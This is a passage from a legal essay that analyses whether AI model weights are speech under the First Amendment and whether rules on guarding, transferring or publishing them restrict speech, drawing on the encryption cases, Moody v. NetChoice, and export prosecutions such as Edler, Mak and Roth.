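Rozenshtein illustrates the problem by printing the source code for a toy model next to a list of its weights. Anyone who knows a little of the programming language Python can follow the code, but even an expert can learn nothing from the list. A real model's list would be many orders of magnitude longer.

The courts in the encryption cases protected source code because programmers read it, and that reasoning is harder to apply to model weights. In its comments to NTIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) concedes that people cannot comprehend weights directly and that this difference may prove important. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights.

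Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, and wrongly read the *Bernstein* panel as denying object code protection. Rozenshtein praises courts for not protecting object code, although *Corley* protected it. The comparison still supports their case against protecting weights, because Judge Newman relied in *Corley* on evidence that programmers read object code. No one could have given him such evidence about the weights of a large model.

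Paradis answers most directly, arguing that nearly all electronic speech is unreadable until a machine decodes it. Nobody can hear a song by looking at the pits in a CD or see a photograph in a string of bits. If speech lost protection because it needed a decoder, the First Amendment would cover little on the internet.

This argument defeats any rule that a file must be readable by eye to count as speech. But decoding a CD reproduces a recording that somebody made, and the result is the same every time. Weights do not reproduce their training data in this way. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, fill roughly 60 terabytes, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, more than 400 times less. The model may reproduce some passages word for word, but it cannot contain the whole collection. Its output also depends on the prompt and often on chance, since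 many systems add some randomness when choosing each word.

Paradis concedes that models abstract from their data far more than a compressed file does, and that they do not usually convey separate ideas as a sentence does. But he argues that the Supreme Court has never made strict scrutiny depend on either point, and that a digital image also encodes a view of the world. However, a photographer can look at an image and decide to show it to someone, while a developer has no equivalent way to see what a model's weights contain and can only try the model on examples.

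Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained models, has begun to change this. In 2024 Salib and his co-authors wrote that a team of leading experts had needed months, and a great deal of computing, just to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal step that represented Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. That November a team at OpenAI trained small models in which almost all the weights were zero, leaving so few connections that people could follow some of them by hand. One group of connections determined whether a quoted string in Python should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

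Researchers can therefore now read some of a model's weights, to a limited extent. But the Anthropic researchers examined a simplified substitute for the model as it handled particular prompts, and they found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of those they tried. The OpenAI models were far less capable than ordinary models that cost as much to train. In September 2025 Mark and Scher still described the inner workings of AI models as largely a mystery to the people who study them.

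Even much better interpretability methods would not be enough to show that weights are speech. A geologist can read a valley's history in its rocks, but that doesn't make the rocks speech, because nobody put the history there for a reader. Interpretability researchers discover what training has produced, which often surprises the developer, so they are closer to geologists than to Newman's programmers reading a colleague's code. The OpenAI models are an exception, because researchers deliberately shaped those weights so that people could follow them. Someone who publishes such a file to show colleagues how a circuit works is doing what Abelson did with his lines of Lisp.

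For ordinary models, interpretability research supports First Amendment protection less directly. When a researcher reports that a model represents Texas by a certain internal pattern, other scientists need the weights to check the claim. The weights are then part of a scientific exchange, as a published data set would be, even though nobody reads them line by line.

### Function

Rozenshtein would protect code only where its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He accepts that there is no sharp line but thinks weights fall clearly on the unprotected side, because people use them mainly to make a machine perform inference. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Securing the Weights*. They argue that sharing weights is conduct because weights are predominantly functional and people do not use them to communicate. They also cite security research that treats weights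 as valuable operational assets at risk of theft, but this adds little to their argument, since protected speech such as an unpublished novel can also be worth stealing.

Paradis argues that model weights are data rather than instructions. He divides an AI system into inputs, outputs, algorithms and the model itself, and says the algorithms tell the computer how to process the weights. Courts have allowed governments to restrict instructions for making drugs or evading taxes under fairly lenient tests, so he would let governments regulate AI algorithms in much the same way. But he would give a language model's weights the full protection of speech, because he thinks they encode a body of speech.

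Paradis is right that a processor does not execute weights, but this distinction doesn't support all that he concludes from it. A developer can run two sets of weights with the same program and get a polite assistant from one and a hacker from the other. Almost all the differences in behavior between models of the same design come from the weights, which Paradis calls data.

Paradis divides the system at nearly the same place as Mark and Scher but protects the opposite half. Oddly, he gives stronger protection to a trillion numbers that nobody can read than to a short program that engineers write, read and argue about. The encryption cases support Mark and Scher here, because the judges protected what programmers write for one another.

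Mark and Scher use the example of a skyscraper. Its plans communicate ideas among architects, engineers and masons, and its appearance may express something to the people who see it, but nobody thinks the First Amendment exempts its fire exits from the building code. They also raise the obvious objection that a language model's function, unlike a skyscraper's, is to produce language. If a thing's purpose is expression, it seems perverse to deny it protection for being functional.

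Salib and his co-authors answer, reasonably, that a general model is a tool people use both to compose and refine their own expression and to do work that expresses nothing, such as designing proteins. The law protects tools for expression, but less than it protects speech. Printing presses are a fair comparison. A government that banned them would violate the First Amendment, but a manufacturer does not speak by selling one to a publisher.

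Paradis limits his claim to language models and leaves models that play Go or predict how proteins fold to the rules for scientific data. This limit has become harder to apply because the same model may now write essays, find flaws in software and operate a computer. Also, if a model learned to break into computers from its own scored attempts, that ability didn't come simply from absorbing people's speech.

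The argument from function also has a weakness, because its result depends on whose use of the weights counts. Rozenshtein considers whether weights deserve protection as scientific data, even though they are as unreadable as a seismograph's raw output. He answers that weights are used primarily to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. Judge Nelson's dissent in *Bernstein* took a similar line. If a court instead follows Judge Fletcher and looks at how specialists use a file, a researcher who posts weights for other researchers may be speaking, even if thousands of other people download the file to run a chatbot.

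The Supreme Court may soon affect this part of the dispute. If it takes the New Jersey gun-file case and agrees with Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) that function has no bearing on whether code is speech, opponents of protection could no longer cite a communicative file's function as a reason it isn't speech. They could still argue that weights communicate nothing.

### Editorial choice

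A newspaper editor speaks by deciding what to print, even without writing any of it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this idea to social media. Florida and Texas had limited by law how large platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also said, as guidance, that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, even if algorithms do the sorting.

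Paradis builds his case for weights on that guidance. The texts in a training collection are speech, and choosing and weighting them is editorial work, on which researchers have written many papers. Copyright law also protects a compilation for the choices behind it, even when the individual items can't be copyrighted. He argues that a model combining protected texts with protected choices should therefore have at least as much protection as its parts. He imagines training one model only on Fox News transcripts and another only on MSNBC's. The two would give very different answers because of the choices made by the person who selected the transcripts.

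His evidence from China is stronger than the thought experiment. Chinese officials review the training data and answers of AI models, so developers remove problematic material and keep lists of sensitive terms, such as "Winnie the Pooh". The officials would probably not do this if they believed that weights carried no ideas.

Others look beyond the choice of data. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, also considers the aims that developers set during training and the limits they place on answers. Anthropic's staff write a constitution, a document that sets out the values they want the company's Claude models to have, and train the models on it. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, compares this practice with *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's planned wedding websites as pure speech, although the state called them a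 commercial product. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, likewise sees a First Amendment problem in laws that regulate the contents of such documents.

These arguments are persuasive that a developer's choices are speech, but less persuasive that the weights file is. A model's constitution is speech because it is a piece of writing, but a model trained on it isn't necessarily speech, just as a meal cooked from a cookbook isn't. In *Moody*, the audience saw the compilation itself when they scrolled through posts that a platform had selected. A model's users don't see the training collection, which training converts into numbers before the developer releases the model. If choices alone were enough, cars and padlocks would also be speech, since their designers make thousands of choices.

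*Moody* leaves room for doubt. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and follow no content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett was not sure that any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave the tool to work out what is hateful. Barthold calls a requirement of human choice at that stage legally wrong and unworkable. He has a point about the practical difficulty, because a judge would have to decide how closely a person must supervise a machine before its work counts as that person's own. But lower courts may take Barrett's doubt seriously, and it applies more strongly to a trained model than to a feed.

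The editorial-choice argument helps developers most when a law tries to dictate editorial choices. Congress might, for example, require every model to praise the President, or forbid training on the work of socialist writers. Salib and his co-authors oppose broad protection, but they agree that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. The January 2025 rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have applied equally to a Fox News model and an MSNBC model, regardless of their viewpoints.

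Even if model weights were pure speech, a limit based only on training compute might qualify for intermediate scrutiny instead of strict scrutiny. The First Amendment fully protects music, but in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test to New York's control of the volume at concerts in Central Park, because the city's reasons had nothing to do with what the musicians played. Paradis therefore concludes too quickly that even a law about the size of language models should face strict scrutiny, just as a law about the resolution of images or the tone of music would.

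### The people who use the model

The arguments so far concern the developer's right to speak. Users have different claims, which do not depend on whether the weights themselves express a message. A user may want a model as a tool for her own expression, as a novelist wants a typewriter. She may also want to receive the information it can provide.

The Center for Democracy & Technology concedes that people cannot read weights. Relying on the second claim, it responds that inference software can "read" them and give users a vast range of text and images for their creative, educational or scientific work. It concludes that weights are arguably more expressive than encryption code. This argument is about what users obtain. Encryption code also lets people safely say things they could not otherwise say, and nobody in the 1990s thought that this alone made the code speech.

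Barthold discusses the right to receive information in more detail. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. Booksellers facing that risk would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would have fewer books to choose from. Barthold reasons that if Americans may receive foreign propaganda and tasteless advertisements, they may also receive the words of a language model.

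The analogy to the "code is speech" cases is incomplete because a human being wrote everything at issue in them. Mark and Scher argue that the sound of a tree falling in a forest doesn't become speech just because somebody hears it. Their objection is stronger when a model acts by itself than when a person uses one. They accept that text a person deliberately creates with a model is probably protected, even if the result isn't quite what she intended.

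In the law review article *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), Salib warns that protecting a model's answers could have dire consequences for safety laws. Salib also reports that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig expects ordinary doctrine to protect the answers and therefore wants judges to rethink that doctrine. Fear of the consequences may well influence judges, but it has no bearing on whether existing law covers the answers.

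Rozenshtein acknowledges that users may have rights even where developers don't. He compares a model to a video game, which the government could not ban from sale even if its object code alone were unprotected. He argues, however, that most people use models on a provider's servers and don't need the weights. That is true, but a hospital that must keep its records on its own machines does need them, as does a researcher who wants to alter a model and see what happens. A user who depends on a provider also gets only the answers that the provider allows. For these users, a right to use the model would mean little without the weights.

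EFF made a similar claim in 2026, when it opposed the June restrictions on two hosted models. It argued, under the heading that code is still speech, that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as language models, though it admitted that AI models raise new questions. The slogan fits this argument only loosely, because the restrictions kept people from using the models and nobody had proposed to publish the weights. The restrictions therefore affected users' interests much more directly than any message in the weights.

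Users' rights also depend heavily on where the users are. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. If the government stops a California company from selling its weights to a firm in Brazil, no American loses a tool or a source of information, so the company has to rely on its own right to speak, which is the hardest claim to make for a file of numbers. A ban on posting the weights online would cut off Americans as well, and their claims would support the company's.

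## Does a rule on guarding or privately transferring weights restrict speech?

In acts (a) to (d) of the running example, the public never receives the weights. The file stays locked on a server in California, or goes to the company's own data centre abroad, to a foreign colleague in the office, or to a foreign buyer. No court has ruled on such a control for weights. But since the 1970s American prosecutors have charged people with sending technical documents abroad, and those cases are closer to acts (b), (c) and (d) than the encryption cases are. A duty to guard the file is easy to defend, but rules on private transfers are harder to classify, and the answer depends largely on the company's reason for the transfer.

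### What the security rules require

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 paper by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 individual professional hackers. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, level 4 the routine operations of leading spy agencies, and level 5 those agencies' highest-priority operations. The paper recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems that few employees can reach. Level 5, according to the paper, would take years of work and need the government's help.

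RAND was only giving advice, but some developers have since adopted measures of this sort. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because weight files are large, such a limit makes them slow to steal. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 16 days to copy out 140 gigabytes, which gives the company time to notice.

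California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the security of model weights but lets companies choose their own measures. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes and transfers.

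In June 2025, New York's legislature went further and passed a version of the RAISE Act that required reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The amended Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on companies' own frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Developers can sign a detailed code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to keep a register of every device and place where they store weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, restrict who can reach them, and guard against insiders. They may substitute equally effective measures. The First Amendment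 doesn't bind the EU, but an American legislature could copy the code's wording. The January 2025 export rule also set security conditions for storing weights, though they applied only to people who received weights under its main exception.

The lighter American laws come closer to regulating speech than the European law does, because requiring a company to describe its security measures compels speech and requiring it to install them does not. Judges are usually lenient toward laws that require companies to disclose facts about their own products, as the March 2026 ruling on training data shows, so SB 53 would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

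### Guarding a file that its owner wants to keep secret

A developer of closed models already wants to keep its weights secret. A law requiring better security costs the developer money but doesn't stop it from saying anything it wants to say. Nor does the law cut off an audience, because it keeps out only people the developer was already trying to keep out. In a 1976 case about advertising by pharmacists, the Supreme Court remarked that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker, and a developer guarding its weights is not trying to communicate them.

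The duty also applies regardless of what the weights express. Mark and Scher compare measures against the theft of weights to the accident-prevention features that American regulators require in nuclear reactors. The comparison fits here because both rules concern what happens if something dangerous gets out.

Federal rules require hospitals to protect electronic patient records, which include notes written by doctors. The argument that those notes are speech is much stronger than the argument that model weights are, yet the duty to secure them doesn't stop doctors from expressing anything. A court could therefore accept that weights are speech and still find that a duty to guard them doesn't restrict speech.

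A developer might object that a weight-security law singles out its industry. In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher refused to treat the encryption rules like a building code, because they specifically named the material that scholars published, and a weight-security law is equally specific. But her concern was that scientists had to ask an official before they could publish, and a company that must encrypt its servers needs no one's permission to speak. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), when officials wanted to close an adult bookshop because prostitutes were working on the premises. The Court held that the First Amendment gave the shop no defence, because the law punished prostitution, which had nothing to do with books.

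### If information is speech

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) seems at first to threaten this reasoning. Vermont had restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing what each doctor prescribed, and barred drug companies from using them in marketing without the doctor's consent. The companies wanted the records because a sales representative who knows a doctor's prescribing habits can make a better pitch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc*, an appeals court had upheld similar laws in New Hampshire and Maine, reasoning that the records had become a commodity, like beef jerky, and that selling them was therefore conduct rather than speech.

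Six justices of the Supreme Court took a different view of Vermont's law. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", as quoted in MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. A developer could argue from this that weights are information, that passing on information is speech, and that a rule about passing on weights is therefore a rule about speech. The argument is not frivolous, because the pharmacy records were also data that companies gathered by the million and sold for profit, and pharmacists were not using them to express opinions.

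But Kennedy did not decide whether the records were speech. He thought there was a strong case that they were, but said the law failed even if they were a commodity. Vermont let insurers and researchers use the records while denying them to marketers. Its legislature had complained that the "marketplace for ideas" about medicines was one-sided, and wanted to make the drug companies' side less persuasive. The legal website Inside Privacy reports that the Court found the law burdened speech based on its content and speaker, and rejected the claim that the burden was only incidental.

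The decision therefore makes an even-handed secrecy rule easier to defend than a selective one. Vermont said that it was protecting doctors' confidentiality, but Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011) notes that the state undercut this explanation by allowing almost every use of the data except marketing. A duty to protect weights from theft doesn't favour any recipient. An export control distinguishes between recipients, since it may let a British firm have a file that a Brazilian firm can't. But if the reason is that the Brazilian firm might leak the file or misuse the model, it is still very different from Vermont's reason. A rule that denied weights only to foreign newspapers, or only to critics of the President, would be much more like Vermont's law.

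A security rule could also become a speech rule if it said that no one outside the company may ever obtain the weights. A developer that wants secrecy would need only the same security measures as before, but one that wants to publish would be banned from doing so, and calling the rule cybersecurity would not help the government. SB 53 avoids this problem by covering only "unreleased" weights, and the European code does so by ending its security commitment for a model once the developer has made the weights available for download. Both leave the decision to publish with the developer, and a legislature that wants to avoid First Amendment problems should do the same.

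### Engineers who sent documents abroad

Someone who wants to send the file to another person is a willing speaker, or at least a willing sender. The leading criminal case about private transfers is *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). The Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), a legal opinion for the State Department, describes the facts. Edler, an American aerospace company, agreed to give a French firm technical help and data for a tape-wrapping program. It applied for export licences, began sending the information before the government decided, and continued after the government refused. At trial it argued that the information was speech, so the government could not require a licence before it was shared. The trial judge disagreed. According to Judge Ely of the Ninth Circuit, the company was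 fined $25,000, and Vernon Edler received a two-year sentence, suspended on condition that he spend ten weekends in custody.

The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial without fully accepting Edler's argument. It held that the government could control "the conduct of assisting foreign enterprises to obtain military equipment" and the expertise that goes with it. To keep this power from interfering with ordinary science, the court read the rules to cover only data significantly and directly related to items on the munitions list. If the data also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the sender knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the forbidden use. The new trial was necessary because the jury had not considered the case on those terms.

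The Department of Justice offered a theory for this result. If one person gives another the information needed to rob a bank as part of an agreed plan, the First Amendment doesn't protect the tip, because the words are part of a joint act. Edler and the French firm were acting together in the same way. A university lecturer who merely suspects that someone in the audience will take the ideas abroad is not acting with anyone, and the Department thought a licence requirement for the lecturer presumptively unconstitutional. It called this the difference between "conspiracy and assembly". Charging a fee does not settle whether speech is protected, since novelists also charge for their books.

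The Department acknowledged a gap in this theory. Robbing a bank is a crime, but American law did not forbid a French company to make weapons parts in France. The Department thought this made no constitutional difference because the United States had a compelling interest in stopping such work and could control only the Americans who helped. That answer looks weaker after *Chiles*, the 2026 case about counselling, where the Supreme Court described the exception as one for speech tied to *separately unlawful* conduct. A Brazilian company breaks no American law by running a language model in Brazil. A government lawyer defending a control on selling weights would do better to argue that the file is not advice.

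In *United States v. Mak*, the documents were plainly military. Chi Mak was a senior engineer at a company in Anaheim, California, that made electrical systems for Navy ships. In October 2005, federal agents stopped his brother and sister-in-law at Los Angeles airport before they could board a flight to Hong Kong, and found a CD in their luggage. It held some harmless files and three encrypted ones, which included a document by Mak on making submarines and warships quieter. A jury convicted Mak of several crimes, including trying to export to China that document and another on power switches, and the judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison.

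In *United States v. Mak* (2012), Mak's lawyers argued at trial that the arms-export law was too vague but did not raise the First Amendment until the appeal, so the appeals judges looked only for plain error. Judge Smith found none. He considered the rules content-neutral because they define technical data by its function rather than by viewpoint, and he held that they passed intermediate scrutiny. Betty Fletcher, who had written the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, sat on the panel and did not dissent. Her two votes are easy to reconcile, since Bernstein wanted to publish his own work and Mak was secretly sending naval technology to China.

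*Mak* matters for weights because it is a published Ninth Circuit ruling, which federal trial courts in California must follow. The documents in that case were also far more like ordinary speech than weights, which are files of numbers, because an engineer wrote them in words and pictures for other engineers to read. If the government can require a licence to send those documents abroad, it should not need a stronger justification to require one for weights.

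This argument is good but has limits. Smith relied on the munitions rules' focus on military technology, whereas a general-purpose model may be used almost entirely for tasks like drafting emails. Under *Edler*, if an export has peaceful uses, the government must show that the sender had reason to know of a forbidden use. The January 2025 rule would have required a licence for many buyers with no forbidden use in mind. And *Holder* had held in 2010 that a ban on giving terrorist groups specialised advice regulated speech by its content, which suggests that a court today might apply a stricter test to an engineer's documents than Smith did. It is less clear that the stricter test would apply to weights, because a developer who hands them over has not given anyone advice.

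### A professor, his students and an unopened laptop

John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, worked as a consultant on an Air Force project to control small military drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. In *United States v. Roth*, Judge Martin (2011) recounts that Roth gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted data and to equipment built for the project. The university's export-control officer told him the data was restricted and that he must not take anything from the project's current phase abroad. In May 2006 he flew to China to lecture, carrying a paper report, further reports on a flash drive and another restricted document on his laptop. He also had a student send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

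The jury convicted Roth on all counts. The Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* reports that he received a 48-month sentence. He appealed, arguing that the data did not yet relate to a military aircraft, that the jury needed to find he knew the items were on the munitions list, and that the evidence did not prove he had wilfully exported one of the documents. The Sixth Circuit rejected all three arguments. Roth then asked the Supreme Court to consider what he had to know to be convicted, according to Export Law Blog, a lawyer's website.

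None of these arguments concerned free speech, which is surprising because Roth was appealing to the court that had decided *Junger*. Nobody asked the court whether showing data to a foreign student is speech or conduct, so *Roth* is no authority for the view that it is conduct. It shows only that prosecutors bring such cases and can win them.

Roth's case bears on act (b) because taking files to China on his laptop and flash drive could be an export even though nobody opened them there. Export law can therefore apply even when nobody learns anything. This helps the government punish people like Roth, and it also weakens the free-speech claim of a company that copies weights to its own servers abroad, because nobody receives a message from the copy.

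### Why it mattered that public information was exempt

The munitions rules do not treat information in the public domain as technical data. Because of this exclusion, the trial judge in *Mak* told the jury that the government had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the information in each document was not public. On appeal, Smith cited the exclusion as evidence that the rules did not burden more speech than necessary, since they did not restrict published scholarship.

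The prosecution wanted to read the exclusion more narrowly. Before the verdict, Export Law Blog warned that this reading would endanger hundreds of universities whose Chinese students learn general engineering principles. Some people later took the conviction to mean that sending even public data to China requires a licence. Export Law Blog, whose author had advised Mak's lawyers on the point, replied that this was wrong, and the jury instructions support him.

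Whether the Constitution *requires* such an exclusion is less certain. Judge Norris (1989), in *United States of America v. George Macarthur Posey, III*, upheld the convictions of a man who sold technical data on military and commercial aircraft. The trial judge had dismissed some arms-export charges because the data was already public. But the Ninth Circuit held that an anti-apartheid law, no longer in force, restricted the export of even public data. It reasoned that sending military data abroad may threaten national security more than disclosing it at home. *Posey* therefore gives the government some support for controlling public data, at least when a person delivers it to a foreign buyer.

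The Justice Department was more cautious in the 1980s. In a second memorandum, it also applied its three-part analysis to the Commerce Department's proposed rules on civilian technology. In a later memorandum, it recalled concluding that those rules, too, would have been an unconstitutional prior restraint on a wide variety of protected speech. Cohn, who represented Bernstein, even cited *Edler* for her own side, because the court had recognised that controls on technical data reach much protected speech.

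Because of the exclusion, a rule on private transfers of weights still leaves a developer free to publish them. That option is of little use to a company whose business depends on secrecy, but it distinguishes the rule from the one Bernstein fought. If BIS kept the licence requirement and dropped the exclusion, *Mak* would be a much weaker precedent for the requirement.

A laboratory might also invoke the separate exclusion for fundamental research, which covers work that scientists ordinarily publish. Yi-Chi Shih tried this after sending specialised chips to China. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Yi-Chi Shih* (2023) restored a guilty verdict that the trial judge had set aside. Export Compliance Daily's *9th Circuit Reverses Calif. Court's Acquittal of Chinese Businessman's Export Control Violation* (2023) quotes the judges as saying that a rational jury could find the chips were not fundamental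 research. A court could reject the exclusion for a research project's weights on the same ground if it sees the weights as the product and the accompanying paper as the research.

### The company's own data centre

In act (b), the company sends the file to itself. A writer who carries a manuscript abroad also sends it to herself, and a ban on carrying manuscripts would worry courts, mainly because it would stop her from showing the manuscript to people there. The company's servers abroad will use the weights to answer customers. Restricting those answers is a different issue from restricting the copy, since the company can often serve the same customers from California.

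Encryption makes the export question harder. A properly encrypted transfer is not an export, but a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and if foreign staff at the site can then inspect them, the company may need a licence. Encryption doesn't change the speech question much, because a rule about who holds the keys is still mostly a rule about security.

### The foreign colleague in California

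The problem is hardest with deemed exports inside a company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the June 2026 order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. But when a company keeps the file on its own servers, a control on weights would mainly affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. He warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the faults that worry the government.

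These researchers have First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court recognised in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech, unlike the foreign organisations abroad in the *Alliance for Open Society* case. So the government can't argue that the recipient has no First Amendment claim, as it could if the recipient were a buyer in Brazil. An American engineer who wants to work with a foreign colleague has rights too.

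But restricting access to a file is different from restricting talk about it. ECCN 4E091 covered only a model's learned numbers, so two colleagues could have discussed its behaviour, its architecture or a strange result without disclosing controlled weights. A rule of that kind affects their conversation only indirectly, by keeping one of them from running experiments on the file. A rule that also covered training methods would restrict what one engineer may tell another, and after *Holder* and *Chiles* the government would struggle to argue that this is conduct rather than speech. Roth's case would not help the government much, because he never raised the issue and had signed a subcontract acknowledging that the work was subject to export controls. An engineer at a private laboratory may have made no such promise to the government.

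An engineer who hands over the weights against the company's wishes has a weaker claim. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court treated the DeCSS program as speech but held that the First Amendment allowed an order against posting it if the program disclosed a trade secret. On remand, a lower court found that the secret was already public and lifted the order. Weights that only their owner holds would be easier to protect as a trade secret.

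### A sale and a joint study

Selling closed weights to a foreign firm resembles what Edler did. The seller contracts with a known buyer and gives it a capability it could not easily build. The buyer usually wants to run the model, not to learn what the seller thinks. A court would probably treat a licence requirement for this sale as a control on supplying a product, regardless of how it viewed weights published in a journal.

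Suppose the California company offers the same file for free to a university in São Paulo, so that researchers there can test a claim in a joint paper about how the model represents cities. They cannot test it without the weights. Both sides are exchanging evidence, and the company is a willing speaker in every ordinary sense. Fletcher's point that a speaker can lose a foreign audience therefore has some force here, and so does *Sorrell*, because the company is passing on information it wants the recipient to study.

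The Justice Department's analysis does not clearly settle the question. The company, like Edler, has an arrangement with a foreign institution, but the arrangement's purpose, like the lecturer's, is scientific discussion. The *Edler* court asked whether the sender had reason to know of a forbidden use. That test would protect most joint studies and let the government stop a sham one. But the university could keep the file after the study, and someone might steal it or use it for something else. The Justice Department noted this difficulty in 1981, writing that a foreign recipient's plans may change while the capability an American helped create remains.

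A licence requirement for this transfer probably burdens speech, even if the file itself isn't speech. A rule could reduce the burden by letting the foreign researchers run their tests on the company's servers, or by exempting named institutions that store the file securely. Neither would remove it entirely, since some experiments require changing the weights and some good laboratories would not be exempted.

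| Act | Likely classification | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Keeping the file locked in California | A duty to guard it regulates conduct | High | A duty that continues after the developer decides to publish |
| (b) Copying it to the company's own data centre abroad | Conduct | Fairly high | Evidence that officials wanted to stop what the model would say to users there |
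| (c) Handing it to a foreign colleague in California | Mostly conduct, with some burden on shared research | Moderate | A rule that also covers conversation about the model, which would restrict speech |
| (d) Selling it to a foreign firm for ordinary use | Conduct | Moderate to high | Selecting buyers by their opinions |
| (d) Sharing it with foreign researchers for a joint study | Conduct with a real burden on scientific speech | Low | Reason to know of a forbidden use, which would favour the government |

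## Can the government restrict the publication of open weights?

Of the six acts in the running example, act (e), posting the weights for anyone to download, is closest to what Daniel Bernstein wanted to do with his encryption code. Export law currently allows act (e), but BIS could probably restrict it with a new regulation. That regulation would be open to challenge as a prior restraint, which the government bears a heavy burden to justify. The doctrine of prior restraint protects only speech, so a research group that posts weights with a paper would be a much better plaintiff than a company that releases them to win customers.

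### What the published exclusion gives a developer

Because of the published exclusion, a developer who posts weights on a public website needs no export licence and doesn't have to check who downloads them, even if one of the users works for a foreign army.

The exclusion also protects some sharing before publication. Under section 734.7, an author may send a manuscript, a computer-readable dataset, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, if the author intends to make the material public once a journal or conference accepts it. Weights could well fit that description. If the California company and its partners in São Paulo planned to publish the weights with their joint paper, they might need no licence even for the private copy. A company that meant to keep the weights secret after the study could not rely on this provision.

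Download licences create some uncertainty, because the exclusion applies only if nothing restricts further dissemination. A licence that lets only approved researchers pass on copies restricts dissemination, but it isn't clear that one forbidding certain uses does. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a standard open-source licence, such as the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the weights.

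Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds another reason to those BIS gave for leaving published weights out of its January 2025 rule, which is that nobody can practically contain weights after publication. That is a good reason not to pursue weights that are already public, but it gives a worried government more reason to act before they are uploaded.

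### Could BIS withdraw the exclusion?

BIS wrote the exclusion for published information into its own regulations and has made exceptions for encryption code and for gun files that a 3D printer can use. It could add another for weights. Under the Export Control Reform Act, it would not have to ask for public comments first. The Act also bars most suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, and that bar defeated the states' challenge to the firearms transfer. A developer could still sue on constitutional grounds.

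A developer would also have a statutory argument. The Act does not let officials use it to control items that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts from the President's control, including "informational materials" in any format. Judge Patel rejected Bernstein's version of this argument because of an older export law, but Congress has since repealed most of that law, so a developer could raise the argument again. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the same exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. The content that TikTok's users share is plainly informational material, but weights are a less obvious case, for the same reasons that it is hard to call them speech.

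In May 2024 a House committee voted 43 to 3 for the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department express power over exports of AI systems and removed the exemption's protection for open models. Congress did not pass it. A law of this kind would settle whether BIS has the statutory power to license publication, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

### From monitoring to the dispute of 2026

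In July 2024 NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. Its report asked officials to consider marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models, search engines and textbooks. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning thresholds set in advance, and restrict access to weights later if the evidence justified it.

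The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to NTIA, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. The institute also considered the line between open and closed models somewhat arbitrary.

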